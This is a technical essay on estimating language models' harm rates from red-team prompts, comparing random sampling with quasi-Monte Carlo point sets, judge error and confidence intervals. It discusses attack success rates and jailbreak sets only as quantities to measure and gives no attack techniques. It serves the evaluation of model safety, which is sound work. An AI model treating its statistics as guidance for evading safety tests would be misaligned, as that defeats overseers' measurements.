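# Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling of red-team prompts to estimate harm rates

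## Harm rates and the error of random sampling

Red teaming a language model means sending it inputs meant to draw out harmful output and recording its responses. Evaluators use it to find faults and, increasingly, to produce a statistic. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced output counted as harmful. Suppose an evaluator sends 1,024 prompts to a model and gets 20 harmful responses, an observed rate of about 2%. A different set of 1,024 prompts would probably have given a different count, so the evaluator needs to know what the 2% estimates and how far off it may be.

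Evaluators usually estimate a harm rate by treating the prompts as a random sample. Mathematicians developed an alternative, quasi-Monte Carlo, for averaging functions of many variables. It replaces the random points with points spread evenly over the space, and for many functions it gives a far more precise average from the same number of points. Whether it can do this for harm rates depends first on how a harm rate is defined, and then on how harm varies from prompt to prompt.

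### What the harm rate averages

A red-team prompt, written x below, is an input that a person or program writes to draw harmful output from a model. It can be a single request or a whole conversation up to the user's latest message. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt on one try and comply on the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, always picked the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Most of these prompts therefore have a small but nonzero probability of producing harm, which is hard to estimate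 from a single response.

Something also has to decide which responses count. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define a judge as a function that takes a response and its prompt and returns 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. The judge may be a person, a search for refusal phrases or another language model. Once the model, its settings and the judge are fixed, every prompt has a harm probability:

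h(x) = the probability that the judge returns 1 for a random response to x.

The harm rate μ is the average of h(x) over prompts, weighted by how likely each prompt is:

μ = Σ P(x) h(x), summed over all possible prompts.

P is the prompt distribution, which gives the probability that the evaluator assumes for each prompt. μ is defined with one response per prompt. Some studies measure a different quantity, counting a prompt as a success if any of many attempts works. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one attack had 392 tries per prompt and the other had one. A prompt with a 1% chance of a harmful response per try has a 98% chance of at least one harmful response in 392 tries.

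A model's harm rate μ depends on the prompt distribution P, so a value of μ can't be interpreted unless P is stated. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 under two distributions: ordinary ChatGPT traffic, and a set of "Challenging Prompts" that had caused misbehavior in the past. Harassment appeared in 63.4 of every 100,000 responses to ordinary traffic and in 21.0% of responses to the challenging set, a ratio of about 330. Sexual content was more common than harassment in ordinary traffic (110.2 per 100,000) but much less common on the challenging prompts (6.7%).

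User traffic is the natural choice of P for estimating how much harm users will encounter, but only the developer has it. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Forecasts based on WildChat differed from later production rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private traffic.

Many evaluators start instead from a taxonomy, a list of kinds of harm with some prompts for each. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) uses about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 categories. That P gives every category the same weight, which is good for coverage, though users presumably don't ask about all 18 equally often. A collection of attacks instead reflects the habits of whoever wrote them. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*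 (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers, about 50 of whom supplied roughly 80% of the attacks.

A second language model can also write the prompts, as in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). P is then the distribution of prompts that model generates, and a test that finds no failures is evidence of low risk on that distribution only. None of these choices of P describes a determined attacker, who searches for prompts where h(x) is high instead of sampling from P.

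### The random-sampling estimate and its error

The simplest way to estimate μ is to draw n prompts independently from P, take one response to each, and let the judge give verdicts Y₁, …, Yₙ, each 0 or 1. The estimate is the harmful fraction:

μ̂ = (Y₁ + … + Yₙ) / n.

Given prompt x, a verdict equals 1 with probability h(x). Averaged over the random choice of prompt, it equals 1 with probability μ, so the estimate is right on average. A variable that is 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise has variance μ(1 − μ). The variances of independent draws add, and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves

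Var(μ̂) = μ(1 − μ) / n.

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true harm rate. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, with μ̂ replacing the unknown μ in the standard error.

The variance in this formula does not depend on how harm is distributed over the prompts. A model that always fails on 2% of prompts and never on the others gives the same variance as a model that fails 2% of the time on every prompt. Placing the prompts more carefully can reduce the error for the first model but not for the second, because all the randomness in the second comes from the responses.

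If μ = 2% and n = 1,024, the variance of one verdict is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, so its standard deviation is 0.14. Dividing by √1,024 = 32 gives a standard error of 0.0044, or about 0.44 percentage points, and a 95% interval of roughly 1.1% to 2.9%. That may be enough to distinguish a 2% model from a 5% model, but not from a 2.5% model. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many prompts (4,096), and cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many (102,400).

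The simple interval is unreliable when the harm rate is near zero. An evaluator who sees no harmful responses would compute a standard error of zero and an interval of no width. The Wilson interval, a standard fix, includes every value of μ that is consistent with the observed count, and it remains sensible when the observed rate is near 0 or 1. *Membrane* (2026), a study of a defense for AI agents, reports no failures on 320 harmful prompts, for which the Wilson interval still extends up to 1.2%.

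### What a test costs and how evaluators report the error

The compute needed for four times as many prompts depends on how many model calls each prompt requires. In the protocol of *The Safety Operator* (2026), a study of safety instructions, the tested model gives R separate responses to each prompt, and a second model judges each response K times, with the majority verdict taken as the result. Each prompt therefore takes R calls to the tested model and R × K calls to the judge. With modest values such as R = 5 and K = 3, that is 20 calls per prompt, or 20,480 calls for the 1,024-prompt test.

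This is not a great burden for short exchanges. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes one operator whose automated agent ran 674 attacks in roughly three hours. At that pace, 1,024 prompts would take about four and a half hours and 4,096 would take about eighteen.

Human red-teamers cost more. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their crowdworkers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, so 1,024 conversations at those 2022 rates would cost between $1,500 and $2,000. Experts would presumably charge much more. Testing agents, which are models that act through software tools, is also expensive because, as Williams and colleagues note, one typical task can involve hundreds of tool calls.

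The same team also took a much larger sample, about 700,000 items of GPT-5.4 traffic, and had AI graders label them. By the formula above, the standard error on the harassment rate is about 3 per 100,000, or 5% of the rate. A developer with that much traffic and cheap graders hardly needs a more efficient sampling method to measure a harm this common. The case for such a method is strongest where a test is slow or needs a human reviewer, and for outside evaluators who can afford a thousand prompts but not a hundred thousand.

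Evaluators have no standard way to report the error. Wan and colleagues and *Membrane* give 95% Wilson intervals. Williams and colleagues draw bars of one standard error, which contain the true rate only about two-thirds of the time. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* puts Claude Opus 4.1's rate of harmless responses to requests that violate its usage policy at 98.76%, with a margin of 0.29 percentage points. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's training to refuse. It also warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts do not represent average production traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card separates the two distributions, with one section on difficult prompts and another on forecasts from simulated deployment.

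The formula for these intervals assumes independent draws from P, but a benchmark assembled by hand is not a random sample from any defined population. An interval around its score describes a hypothetical population of similar prompts. It does not account for the difference between the harm rate in that population and in the population the reader cares about. On the GPT-5.4 figures, the two rates can differ by a factor of hundreds.

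### Judge error

A mistaken judge shifts the result whichever way the evaluator picks the prompts. Let α be the rate that a perfect judge would find, t the chance that the actual judge flags a truly harmful response, and f the chance that it flags a harmless one. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected result is

μ = tα + f(1 − α).

If the true harm rate α is 2%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses but also flags 2% of harmless ones, the flagged rate μ is 3.8%, nearly double α. Using more prompts, or placing them better, only brings the estimate closer to 3.8%.

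Wan and colleagues ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 responses, 520 from each of two Llama models under the same attack. One author's hand labels gave attack success rates of 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models, while the automated judges gave rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. Sampling error on 520 responses at these rates is a little under one percentage point, so in this experiment the choice of judge affected the estimated rate more than random sampling did.

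A small set of reliable labels can correct for the automated judge's errors. One method takes the judge's average on a large sample and adds the human average minus the automated average on a small one. Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2025) extend this method in *QuEst*. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) addresses how many human reviews to use to keep costs lowest, and assigns fewer of them to the kinds of response on which the automated judge predicts human ratings well.

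### Spreading the prompts evenly

If a quarter of P concerns fraud, a random sample of 1,024 prompts contains 256 fraud prompts on average, but the actual number typically differs from 256 by about 14. When fraud prompts are more harmful than the rest, having too many of them raises the estimate and having too few lowers it. An evaluator can remove this error by sampling exactly 256 fraud prompts. This method, called stratified sampling, removes the part of the variance that comes from differences between the groups.

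How much that helps depends on how well the features an evaluator can measure in advance predict harm. Suppose P divides equally among four topics with harm rates of 0%, 0%, 1% and 7%, which again average 2%. Taking exactly 256 prompts from each topic lowers the standard error only from 0.44 to 0.43 percentage points. Suppose instead that only one recognizable kind of prompt elicits harm, and that it makes up 2% of P and always does so. Giving that kind its exact share of the sample removes nearly all the error.

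With stratification, the groups also soon outnumber the prompts, since ten features with ten levels each make ten billion groups. Quasi-Monte Carlo can leave groups empty because it places points by a fixed construction so that boxes of many shapes, across many features at once, each contain close to their proportional share of the sample. Discrepancy measures how far these shares are off. In favorable cases, the error of the estimate falls almost in proportion to 1/n, so doubling the number of prompts nearly halves it.

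As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of quasi-Monte Carlo sampling on red-team prompts. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Program Synthesis for Quasi-Monte Carlo Design* (Sadikov, 2026) has the closest title, but it describes using a language model to write programs that construct better point sets, rather than using point sets to test a language model. The case for evenly spread red-team prompts therefore rests on theory and on results from related tasks.

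Some of those results are encouraging. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) looks at how to replace a large benchmark with 70 to 200 of its prompts, using only their text. The best method represented each prompt's meaning as a vector and chose a subset so that every prompt in the benchmark was close to one in the subset. Across 35 benchmarks, 18 models and 61,000 prompts, it beat random selection and twelve other methods. In *Consistent and Distinctive* (2026), Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues picked prompts that were all unlike one another and cut four benchmarks by 25–48% on average at their stricter settings. Their rankings of 66 models hardly changed from one selection to the next, but in about 16% of configurations they differed noticeably from the full benchmark's ranking.

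*ReLE* (2026) uses stratification to cut the cost of benchmarking Chinese language models, assigning more questions to the subjects where a model's results vary most. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) reports that stratified sampling of search queries reduced the smallest detectable effect by a factor of ten. But the project also replaced human labels with cheaper automated ones, which allowed much larger samples, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from stratification.

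The benchmark studies differ from harm-rate estimation in two important ways. They measure scores that are mostly far from zero, whereas at a harm rate of 2%, about 20 responses in a thousand are informative. Also, a subset chosen for variety over-represents unusual prompts, so its plain average does not estimate μ under P. Quasi-Monte Carlo avoids the second problem because its points follow P, but only if the evaluator can first describe prompts by coordinates in which an even spread is meaningful.

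## Low-discrepancy points and what they guarantee

Suppose an evaluator has such coordinates: s numbers between 0 and 1 that together determine a prompt, set up so that a uniformly random point in the s-dimensional unit cube gives a random prompt from P. The harm rate is then the average of a function f over the cube,

μ = ∫ f(x) dx,

where f(x) is the harm verdict or harm probability of the prompt with coordinates x. Mathematicians call f the integrand. Random sampling and quasi-Monte Carlo both estimate μ by the plain average of f at n points.

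A regular grid works badly for sampling a cube with many coordinates. With s = 10 coordinates, a grid of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 points has only two values per coordinate. If harm depends mainly on one coordinate, the evaluator has in effect tried two prompts 512 times each.

### Constructing the points

The simplest low-discrepancy construction covers the interval from 0 to 1. The Dutch mathematician Johannes van der Corput published it in 1935. Number the points from 0, write each number i in binary, reverse its digits and put them after the point. For the first eight points, with i written in three digits, this gives:

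| i | i in binary | Digits reversed | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 1 | 001 | 0.100 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 010 | 0.010 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 011 | 0.110 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.001 | 1/8 |
| 5 | 101 | 0.101 | 5/8 |
| 6 | 110 | 0.011 | 3/8 |
| 7 | 111 | 0.111 | 7/8 |

In binary, even numbers end in 0 and odd numbers in 1, so consecutive points alternate between the left and right halves of the interval. The last two binary digits of i determine the quarter. In general, any 2^r consecutive points include exactly one in each of 2^r equal subintervals. An evaluator who stops after four points has one in each quarter, and the next four points fill the gaps.

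Halton points extend this to s coordinates by using a different base for each, usually the first s primes. In two dimensions, with bases 2 and 3, if the square is divided into a grid of 8 × 9 = 72 equal cells, any 72 consecutive points include exactly one in each cell. Large bases spread the points less evenly. The tenth and eleventh coordinates use bases 29 and 31, and the first 29 points climb in steps of 1/29 and 1/31, so they all lie on a diagonal line. Permuting the digits improves the spread.

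Sobol' points, which the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' introduced in 1967, use base 2 for every coordinate. The program writes the binary digits of i as a column, lowest digit first, and multiplies it by a matrix of zeros and ones, with 1 + 1 = 0. The digits of the result, placed after the point, are the coordinate. Each coordinate has its own matrix. The identity matrix gives the van der Corput points, and the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) turns i = 0, 1, 2, 3 into 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.25. Pairing the two gives four points in the square:

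(0, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0.25, 0.75), (0.75, 0.25).

The four vertical strips of width ¼, the four horizontal strips of height ¼, and the four quadrants make twelve boxes, and each box contains exactly one of the four points.

Such a set is called a (t,m,s)-net. Its definition uses boxes in which each side is one of 2^k equal pieces of the unit interval, where k is a nonnegative integer that can differ between sides. A (t,m,s)-net in base 2 is a set of n = 2^m points in s dimensions such that every one of these boxes with volume 2^t/n contains exactly 2^t points. A smaller t means finer balance, and with t = 0 every box of volume 1/n contains exactly one point. Art Owen gives an example in *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration* (2026) of 32 points in the square that balance boxes of six shapes. There are 32 boxes of each shape, so 192 boxes each contain exactly one point. Ordinary stratified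 sampling with 32 points and 32 groups would balance only one of the six shapes.

The t value of Sobol' points grows with the number of coordinates, although small groups of coordinates can have a much smaller t than the full set, and each single coordinate has t = 0. A group with value t needs at least 2^(t+1) points before the definition guarantees any balance. An evaluator using 1,024 points can therefore expect good balance in one or two features at a time, but much less in ten features jointly.

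Most software uses the Sobol' matrices that Stephen Joe and Frances Kuo published in 2008. Sadikov used a language model to search for alternatives and found some with lower error on several 32-dimensional option-pricing problems. Faure points, from 1982, achieve t = 0 in any number of dimensions s, but their base must be a prime no smaller than s. Ten coordinates require base 11, so the natural set sizes are powers of 11, such as 121, 1,331 and 14,641.

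### Why the number of points matters

The boxes hold equal numbers of points only when n is a power of the base. Sobol' points use base 2, so n should be a number such as 512, 1,024 or 2,048. With n = 1,000, some boxes have too few points. Owen warns that 1,000 points could give a much less accurate estimate than 1,024, and a less accurate one even than 512. Adding or removing one point changes an average by roughly 1/n, and the error of a complete set can be smaller than that. Random samples of ordinary size are almost never that accurate, so evaluators used to them have no reason to expect one prompt to matter.

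Dropping points, another habit from random sampling, also causes trouble. Keeping every second point in the table above leaves 0, 1/4, 1/8 and 3/8, all in the left half. Some users skip the first Sobol' point because it lies at the corner of the cube, but the remaining points generally no longer form a net. In red teaming, points are likely to be lost when a prompt times out or the judge cannot score a response. Rerunning that prompt is better than dropping it.

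An evaluator who can run exactly 1,000 prompts could use 512 Sobol' points. The evaluator could also use 1,000 Halton points. In high dimensions, Halton points have few, if any, especially good sample sizes, so little is lost by using that number.

### Discrepancy, variation and the Koksma–Hlawka inequality

The most common version of discrepancy, star discrepancy, considers only boxes with one corner at the origin. Such a box contains every point whose coordinates are below some limits a₁, …, a_s, and its volume is a₁ × … × a_s. The star discrepancy is

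D* = the largest value of |share of points in the box − volume of the box| over all choices of the limits.

The eight van der Corput points have D* = 1/8, because a very short interval starting at 0 contains one of the eight points but has almost no length. With 1,024 van der Corput points, D* is 1/1,024, or about 0.001, while for 1,024 random points on a line it is typically around 0.03.

The error of an average also depends on the function. In one dimension, the variation of f is the total distance that its graph travels up and down. A function that is 1 on an interval in the middle and 0 elsewhere goes up once and down once, so its variation is 2. With several coordinates, Hardy–Krause variation also counts how much the effect of one coordinate depends on the others. For a smooth function it is

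V(f) = Σ ∫ |∂ᵘf| dx_u, summed over every nonempty group u of coordinates,

where ∂ᵘ differentiates once with respect to each coordinate in the group and the remaining coordinates equal 1. For f = x₁x₂ there are three groups, each integral is 1, and the variation is 3. Ten coordinates have 1,023 groups.

The Koksma–Hlawka inequality combines the two quantities:

|μ̂ − μ| ≤ D* × V(f).

The discrepancy D* depends only on the points, and the variation V(f) depends only on the function. We can understand the inequality by building f from a stack of steps, each constant on a box with a corner at the origin and zero outside it. The fraction of points in each box differs from the box's volume by at most D*, so the average of f over the points differs from its true average by at most D* times the total height of the steps, which is V(f).

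If harm fills one interval in the middle of a single coordinate, V(f) = 2, so the harm rate estimated from 1,024 van der Corput points is off by at most 2/1,024, or about 0.2 percentage points. This bound always holds, whereas the 95% interval from 1,024 random prompts at a 2% harm rate extends about 0.9 points on either side of the estimate and may not contain the true rate.

But evaluators can almost never use the inequality as an error bar. Owen (2025), in *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo*, notes that the usual algorithm for D* takes on the order of n^(1+s/2) steps, which is about 10¹⁸ for 1,024 points in ten dimensions. The variation is far harder to compute than μ. For harm verdicts, the variation is usually infinite when two or more coordinates matter, because the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts rarely runs parallel to the axes.

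### The textbook error rate is empty at realistic sizes

The standard argument for quasi-Monte Carlo is that its error shrinks faster than the error of random sampling, which shrinks like n^(−1/2). Mathematicians have constructed sets of n points whose discrepancy is at most a constant times (log n)^(s−1)/n, so for a function of finite variation the error shrinks at least that fast. For any fixed dimension s, this bound is much smaller than n^(−1/2) once n is large enough.

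The bound guarantees nothing for practical numbers of prompts. With s = 10 and n = 1,024, the natural logarithm of n is 6.93, so the bound without its unknown constant is 6.93⁹/1,024, or about 36,000. Discrepancy is a difference between two shares, so it can never exceed 1. Without the constant, the bound falls below 1 at about 25 trillion points and below n^(−1/2) at about 10³⁴.

These large powers of the logarithm do not seem to appear in practice. Owen and Pan (2021), in *Where are the logs?*, report that the developers of one software package limited it to 12 dimensions because of the bound, yet in 1995 other researchers successfully applied quasi-Monte Carlo to financial problems with 360. One reason for the mismatch is that the bound covers the worst possible function for each n, while an evaluator has one model with one pattern of harm. Owen and Pan tried to construct a fixed function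 of finite variation on which Sobol' or Halton points provably need more than one factor of log n. They could not, although they proved that such functions exist in higher dimensions. They also cite earlier experiments in which a function's variance predicted the accuracy of quasi-Monte Carlo better than its variation did. This is encouraging for verdicts, because their variance is always finite.

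The theory for fixed points therefore gives an evaluator no usable bound. Randomizing the points gives better guarantees and a way to measure the error.

### Random shifts and scrambling

The simplest randomization is a random shift. The evaluator draws one random point in the cube, adds it to every point in the set and wraps around at 1. For example, a shift of 0.3 moves 0.875 to 0.175. Each point is then uniformly distributed, while the spacing between points stays the same.

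Scrambling, which Owen introduced in 1995, works on the digits instead. In base 2, it treats each coordinate as follows:

1. Toss a coin. On heads, swap the left and right halves of the interval, together with the points in them.
2. Toss a separate coin for each half. On heads, swap its two quarters.
3. Continue with eighths, sixteenths and so on, until each small interval contains a single point.
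4. Move each point to a random position within its small interval.

For 1,024 points this takes 1,023 new coin tosses for each coordinate. The swaps move whole boxes, so boxes that had equal numbers of points still do, and the scrambled set is still a net. Each point, on its own, is equally likely to land anywhere in the cube. Another version, which multiplies the Sobol' matrices by random ones, takes less computation and has the same variance. In practice a program generates all the tosses from one random number, the seed, so anyone with the seed can reproduce the points exactly.

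Scrambled nets have three guarantees that hold for any function with finite variance σ², however abruptly it changes. Harm verdicts always qualify because they are either 0 or 1, so their variance is at most ¼.

- The estimate is unbiased: its average over all possible scrambles is μ.
- Its variance is o(1/n), which means that n times the variance tends to 0 as n grows. Random sampling has a variance of exactly σ²/n, so the variance ratio eventually exceeds any limit.
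- For every n, the variance is at most Γσ²/n, where the gain coefficient Γ is a number that depends on the points and not on f.

The o(1/n) guarantee does not specify a rate, so an evaluator cannot use it to determine whether 1,024 prompts are enough to see a benefit. For smoother functions, the variance falls roughly like 1/n² when the Hardy–Krause variation is finite and roughly like 1/n³ when f has well-behaved derivatives, in both cases up to powers of log n.

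Γ limits how much worse than random sampling the method can do on a function it suits badly. The bound comes from splitting f into pieces that vary on different scales, from differences between the two halves of the cube down to differences between tiny boxes. Pieces that are constant on boxes the net balances contribute no error. The finest pieces contribute as much as they would under random sampling, and pieces on scales in between can contribute up to Γ times as much. As n grows, the net balances smaller boxes, so more of the pieces contribute no error.

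For scrambled Faure points, Γ is at most e ≈ 2.718 in any number of dimensions, so their standard error is never more than 1.65 times that of random sampling. The guarantee for Sobol' points is much weaker. Pan and Owen (2021) proved in *The nonzero gain coefficients of Sobol's sequences are always powers of two* that Γ is at most 2^(t+s−1), which grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, s, though Γ can't exceed n. With ten coordinates and 1,024 points, their formula makes Γ either 512 or 1,024. If Γ = n, the variance is only guaranteed to be at most σ², the variance from testing a single random prompt.

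Only a contrived function comes close to that limit, such as a ten-dimensional checkerboard on which all the points happen to fall on squares of one color. Owen reports that scrambled Sobol' points, despite their weaker guarantee, are usually more accurate than scrambled Faure points, and that randomized quasi-Monte Carlo seldom does worse than random sampling. For evaluators who want more protection, *Coarse scrambling for Sobol' and Niederreiter sequences* (2025) describes a scramble for which Γ grows only in proportion to log s.

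### An exact case in one dimension

In one dimension, we can calculate exactly how much an even spread helps. Suppose we space n points 1/n apart and shift the whole grid by one random amount. Suppose also that the model always fails on prompts in an interval of length p and never fails elsewhere, so that μ = p.

The interval is np grid steps long. Split this number into a whole part k and a fractional part θ. Wherever the shift puts the grid, the interval contains either k or k + 1 points. The average count has to be np = k + θ, so the count is k + 1 with probability θ and k with probability 1 − θ. Such a count has variance θ(1 − θ). The estimate is the count divided by n, so

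Var(μ̂) = θ(1 − θ)/n².

If the harm rate p is 2% and the evaluator samples n = 1,024 prompts, the expected number of harmful responses is np = 20.48. The evaluator sees 21 harmful responses with probability 0.48 and 20 otherwise. The standard error of the estimated harm rate is √(0.48 × 0.52)/1,024, or about 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.44 percentage points for random sampling. The variance ratio is about 80, so random sampling would need some 82,000 prompts to match that standard error.

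The evaluator doesn't know p or θ, but θ(1 − θ) is never more than ¼, so the standard error is at most 1/(2n). With 1,000 points, np would be exactly 20 and the error would be zero, but the evaluator couldn't plan for this without knowing p. If harm fills j separate intervals, their errors can add up, and the limit becomes j/(2n).

Scrambled points follow the same formula in at least one case. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (Jain, Hickernell and colleagues, 2025) considers a function that is 1 below x = 1/3 and 0 above it, and finds a variance of 2/(9n²) when n is a power of two. This equals θ(1 − θ)/n², because θ is then either 1/3 or 2/3.

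The improvement over random sampling is large only when n is well above 1/p, so that the interval reliably contains several points. If np is less than 1, then θ = np and the variance is p(1 − np)/n, which is barely below the p(1 − p)/n of random sampling when np is small. At a harm rate of 2%, 1/p is 50, and eight evenly spaced points reduce the variance by only 14%.

The example is also favorable because a single coordinate determines the outcome and the model's responses to a given prompt never vary, so none of the error comes from the responses.

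### Error bars from independent replicates

An evaluator who has run one scrambled set can't estimate the variance of its estimate with the usual formula, μ̂(1 − μ̂)/n, because the formula assumes independent prompts. In the example above, it would give a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points when the true value is 0.05, so the evaluator couldn't show that the estimate is much more precise than one from independent prompts.

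The standard solution is to repeat the test with R different seeds. Each seed gives a separate set of n points and a separate estimate, and these R estimates are independent and unbiased. The evaluator reports their average, with the interval

average ± t × S/√R,

where S is the standard deviation of the R estimates and t comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the small number of replicates. For 95% confidence, t is 2.26 with ten replicates and 2.78 with five.

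Dividing a fixed number of prompts into replicates makes the estimate less precise, because errors shrink faster with n than with R. In the one-dimensional example, dividing the 1,024 prompts into eight sets of 128 raises the standard error of the average from 0.05 to 0.14 percentage points, still about a third of the standard error for random sampling. It also creates a risk that the interval will have no width. Each set yields either two or three harmful responses, and in about one test in 90 all eight sets yield the same number, which makes S zero even though the estimate is wrong.

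#### How reliable the intervals are

The theory behind the t interval requires a large number of replicates, R. *Sufficient conditions for central limit theorems and confidence intervals* (2024) derives how fast R must grow with n for the interval to be valid in the limit. For small R, the evidence for the interval's validity comes from simulations.

*Confidence Intervals for Randomized Quasi-Monte Carlo Estimators* (L'Ecuyer, Nakayama and colleagues, 2023), the largest such study, compared the t interval with two bootstrap methods, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the replicates. It covered 2,400 combinations of six functions with known averages, five kinds of randomized points, four dimensions from 4 to 32, five set sizes from 64 to 16,384, and four replicate counts (5, 10, 20 and 30). For each combination, it computed 1,000 intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% and counted a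 method as failing if fewer than 92.7% of its intervals contained the true value.

The percentile bootstrap, probably the best-known version, failed in 1,698 of the 2,400 cases. The more refined bootstrap t failed in 81, and the plain t interval failed in only 3. The t interval's 15 lowest coverage rates all came from cases with five replicates, which suggests using ten or more.

This result surprised the researchers because the bootstrap t had done better in earlier work on other problems. Their explanation is that the t interval works well with occasional extreme values but not with a lopsided distribution, and the randomized estimates in their study were never very lopsided.

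One of the six test functions resembles a harm verdict. It equals 1 when a sum of equally weighted inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, and it averages about 16%. On this function the bootstrap t sometimes gave infinitely long intervals, because with only five replicates several of the estimates could be identical. L'Ecuyer and colleagues did not test rare events, which they warn could produce very lopsided estimates. Estimating a 2% harm rate from small sets is closer to that case than any of their test functions, so the t interval may not perform as well as it did in their study.

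#### Intervals with guaranteed coverage

Verdicts are always 0 or 1, so the average of a set of them lies between 0 and 1. This bound allows intervals with guaranteed coverage for any number of replicates. Jain and colleagues adapted a method that constructs such intervals using imaginary bets.

For each candidate harm rate m, a bettor starts with $1 and bets on whether the next replicate's estimate Y will be above or below m. Each bet multiplies the bettor's money by 1 + λ(Y − m), where the bettor picks λ before seeing Y. If m is the true harm rate, no strategy has an expected profit, and the bettor has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If m is wrong, a good strategy tends to make money. The 95% interval contains every m for which the bettor never reached $20. The recommended version splits the initial $1 between a bettor who bets high and one who bets low.

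The guarantee makes the intervals wider. In simulations with four kinds of function, including one with a jump, the ordinary intervals were narrower than the betting intervals 99.6% of the time. The guarantee also requires many replicates, which leaves few points for each set. To find the best division of a budget of N evaluations, Jain and colleagues used a related formula for the half-width,

√(2v log(2/α)/R) + log(2/α)/(3R),

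where v is the variance of one replicate's estimate and α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. If v falls like 1/n², the best n grows only like the cube root of N. For the function that is 1 below x = 1/3 and a budget of 1,024, the best choice is 128 replicates of just 8 points. The interval is then 4.7 percentage points wide in total, compared with 8.2 for independent points.

At a harm rate of 2%, this advantage disappears. With the shifted-grid variance, the same formula gives a half-width of 1.3 percentage points for 1,024 independent prompts, 1.4 with two points per replicate, and 2.1 with eight. Larger sets do worse. Small sets hardly reduce the variance at this harm rate, as the exact calculation showed, and large sets leave too few replicates. With a harm rate this low and a budget of about a thousand prompts, an evaluator who wants guaranteed coverage would do better to sample at random.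 An evaluator willing to accept an approximate t interval may still benefit from the even spread.

### Gains on engineering functions

To show how the method performs in practice, Owen tested it on five functions from science and engineering with between 6 and 10 inputs. He used ten replicates of scrambled Sobol' points and compared the variance of their average with that of random sampling for the same total number of points. The variance ratios were:

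| Function | 1,024 points per replicate | 8,192 points | 524,288 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 3.4 | 28 | 585 |
| Borehole | 10,600 | 26,000 | 8.0 million |
| Piston | 11,800 | 54,400 | 88 million |
| Wing weight | 280,000 | 2.1 million | 2.0 × 10¹² |
| OTL circuit | 2.1 million | 47 million | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ |

With only ten replicates these ratios are rough, but differences this large cannot be due to chance. The ratios also depend heavily on the function. At 1,024 points per replicate, the ratio for the circuit is about 600,000 times the ratio for the robot arm, although the points came from the same construction.

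Owen attributes the large ratios partly to the small number of inputs and the relatively simple formulas, and notes that most of the functions are bounded. Gains are generally largest when each input acts mostly alone or with a few others. It is hard to tell in advance whether a new function is like that, so he recommends running a few replicates and checking how much they differ.

The formulas for a wing's weight or a circuit's voltage give outputs that change gradually with their inputs, while a harm verdict jumps between 0 and 1, so the variance ratios in the millions are a poor guide to red teaming. A ratio of 3.4, like the robot arm's, would still be useful, because a test with 10,240 prompts would be as precise as a random sample of about 35,000.

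## Turning red-team prompts into points in a cube

Low-discrepancy points are lists of numbers, so an evaluator needs a map φ that turns each point x of the s-dimensional unit cube into a prompt φ(x). Many points can give the same prompt. The map must reproduce P, meaning that for every set A of prompts, the points that φ sends into A fill a fraction P(A) of the cube. The integrand is then f(x) = h(φ(x)).

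### Why the choice of map matters

Many maps meet this requirement. With random sampling, any of them produces draws from P, so the variance of the estimate is always μ(1 − μ)/n. The accuracy of quasi-Monte Carlo also depends on where the map places the harmful prompts in the cube.

Take a pool of 102,400 equally likely prompts, of which 2,048 (2%) always draw a harmful response and the rest never do. The evaluator numbers them from 0 and lets a single coordinate x select prompt number 102,400x, rounded down. A randomly shifted grid of 1,024 points then tests every hundredth prompt from a random start. The error depends entirely on the order of the list:

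| Order of the list | Harmful responses among the 1,024 | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All harmful prompts next to one another | 20 or 21 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled | about 12 to 29 in most tests | 0.44 |
| Harmful prompts at the same two places in every hundred | none, or all 1,024 | 14 |

The shuffled list gives the same precision as random sampling. The last list is a contrived worst case, in which the whole test is no more precise than a single random prompt.

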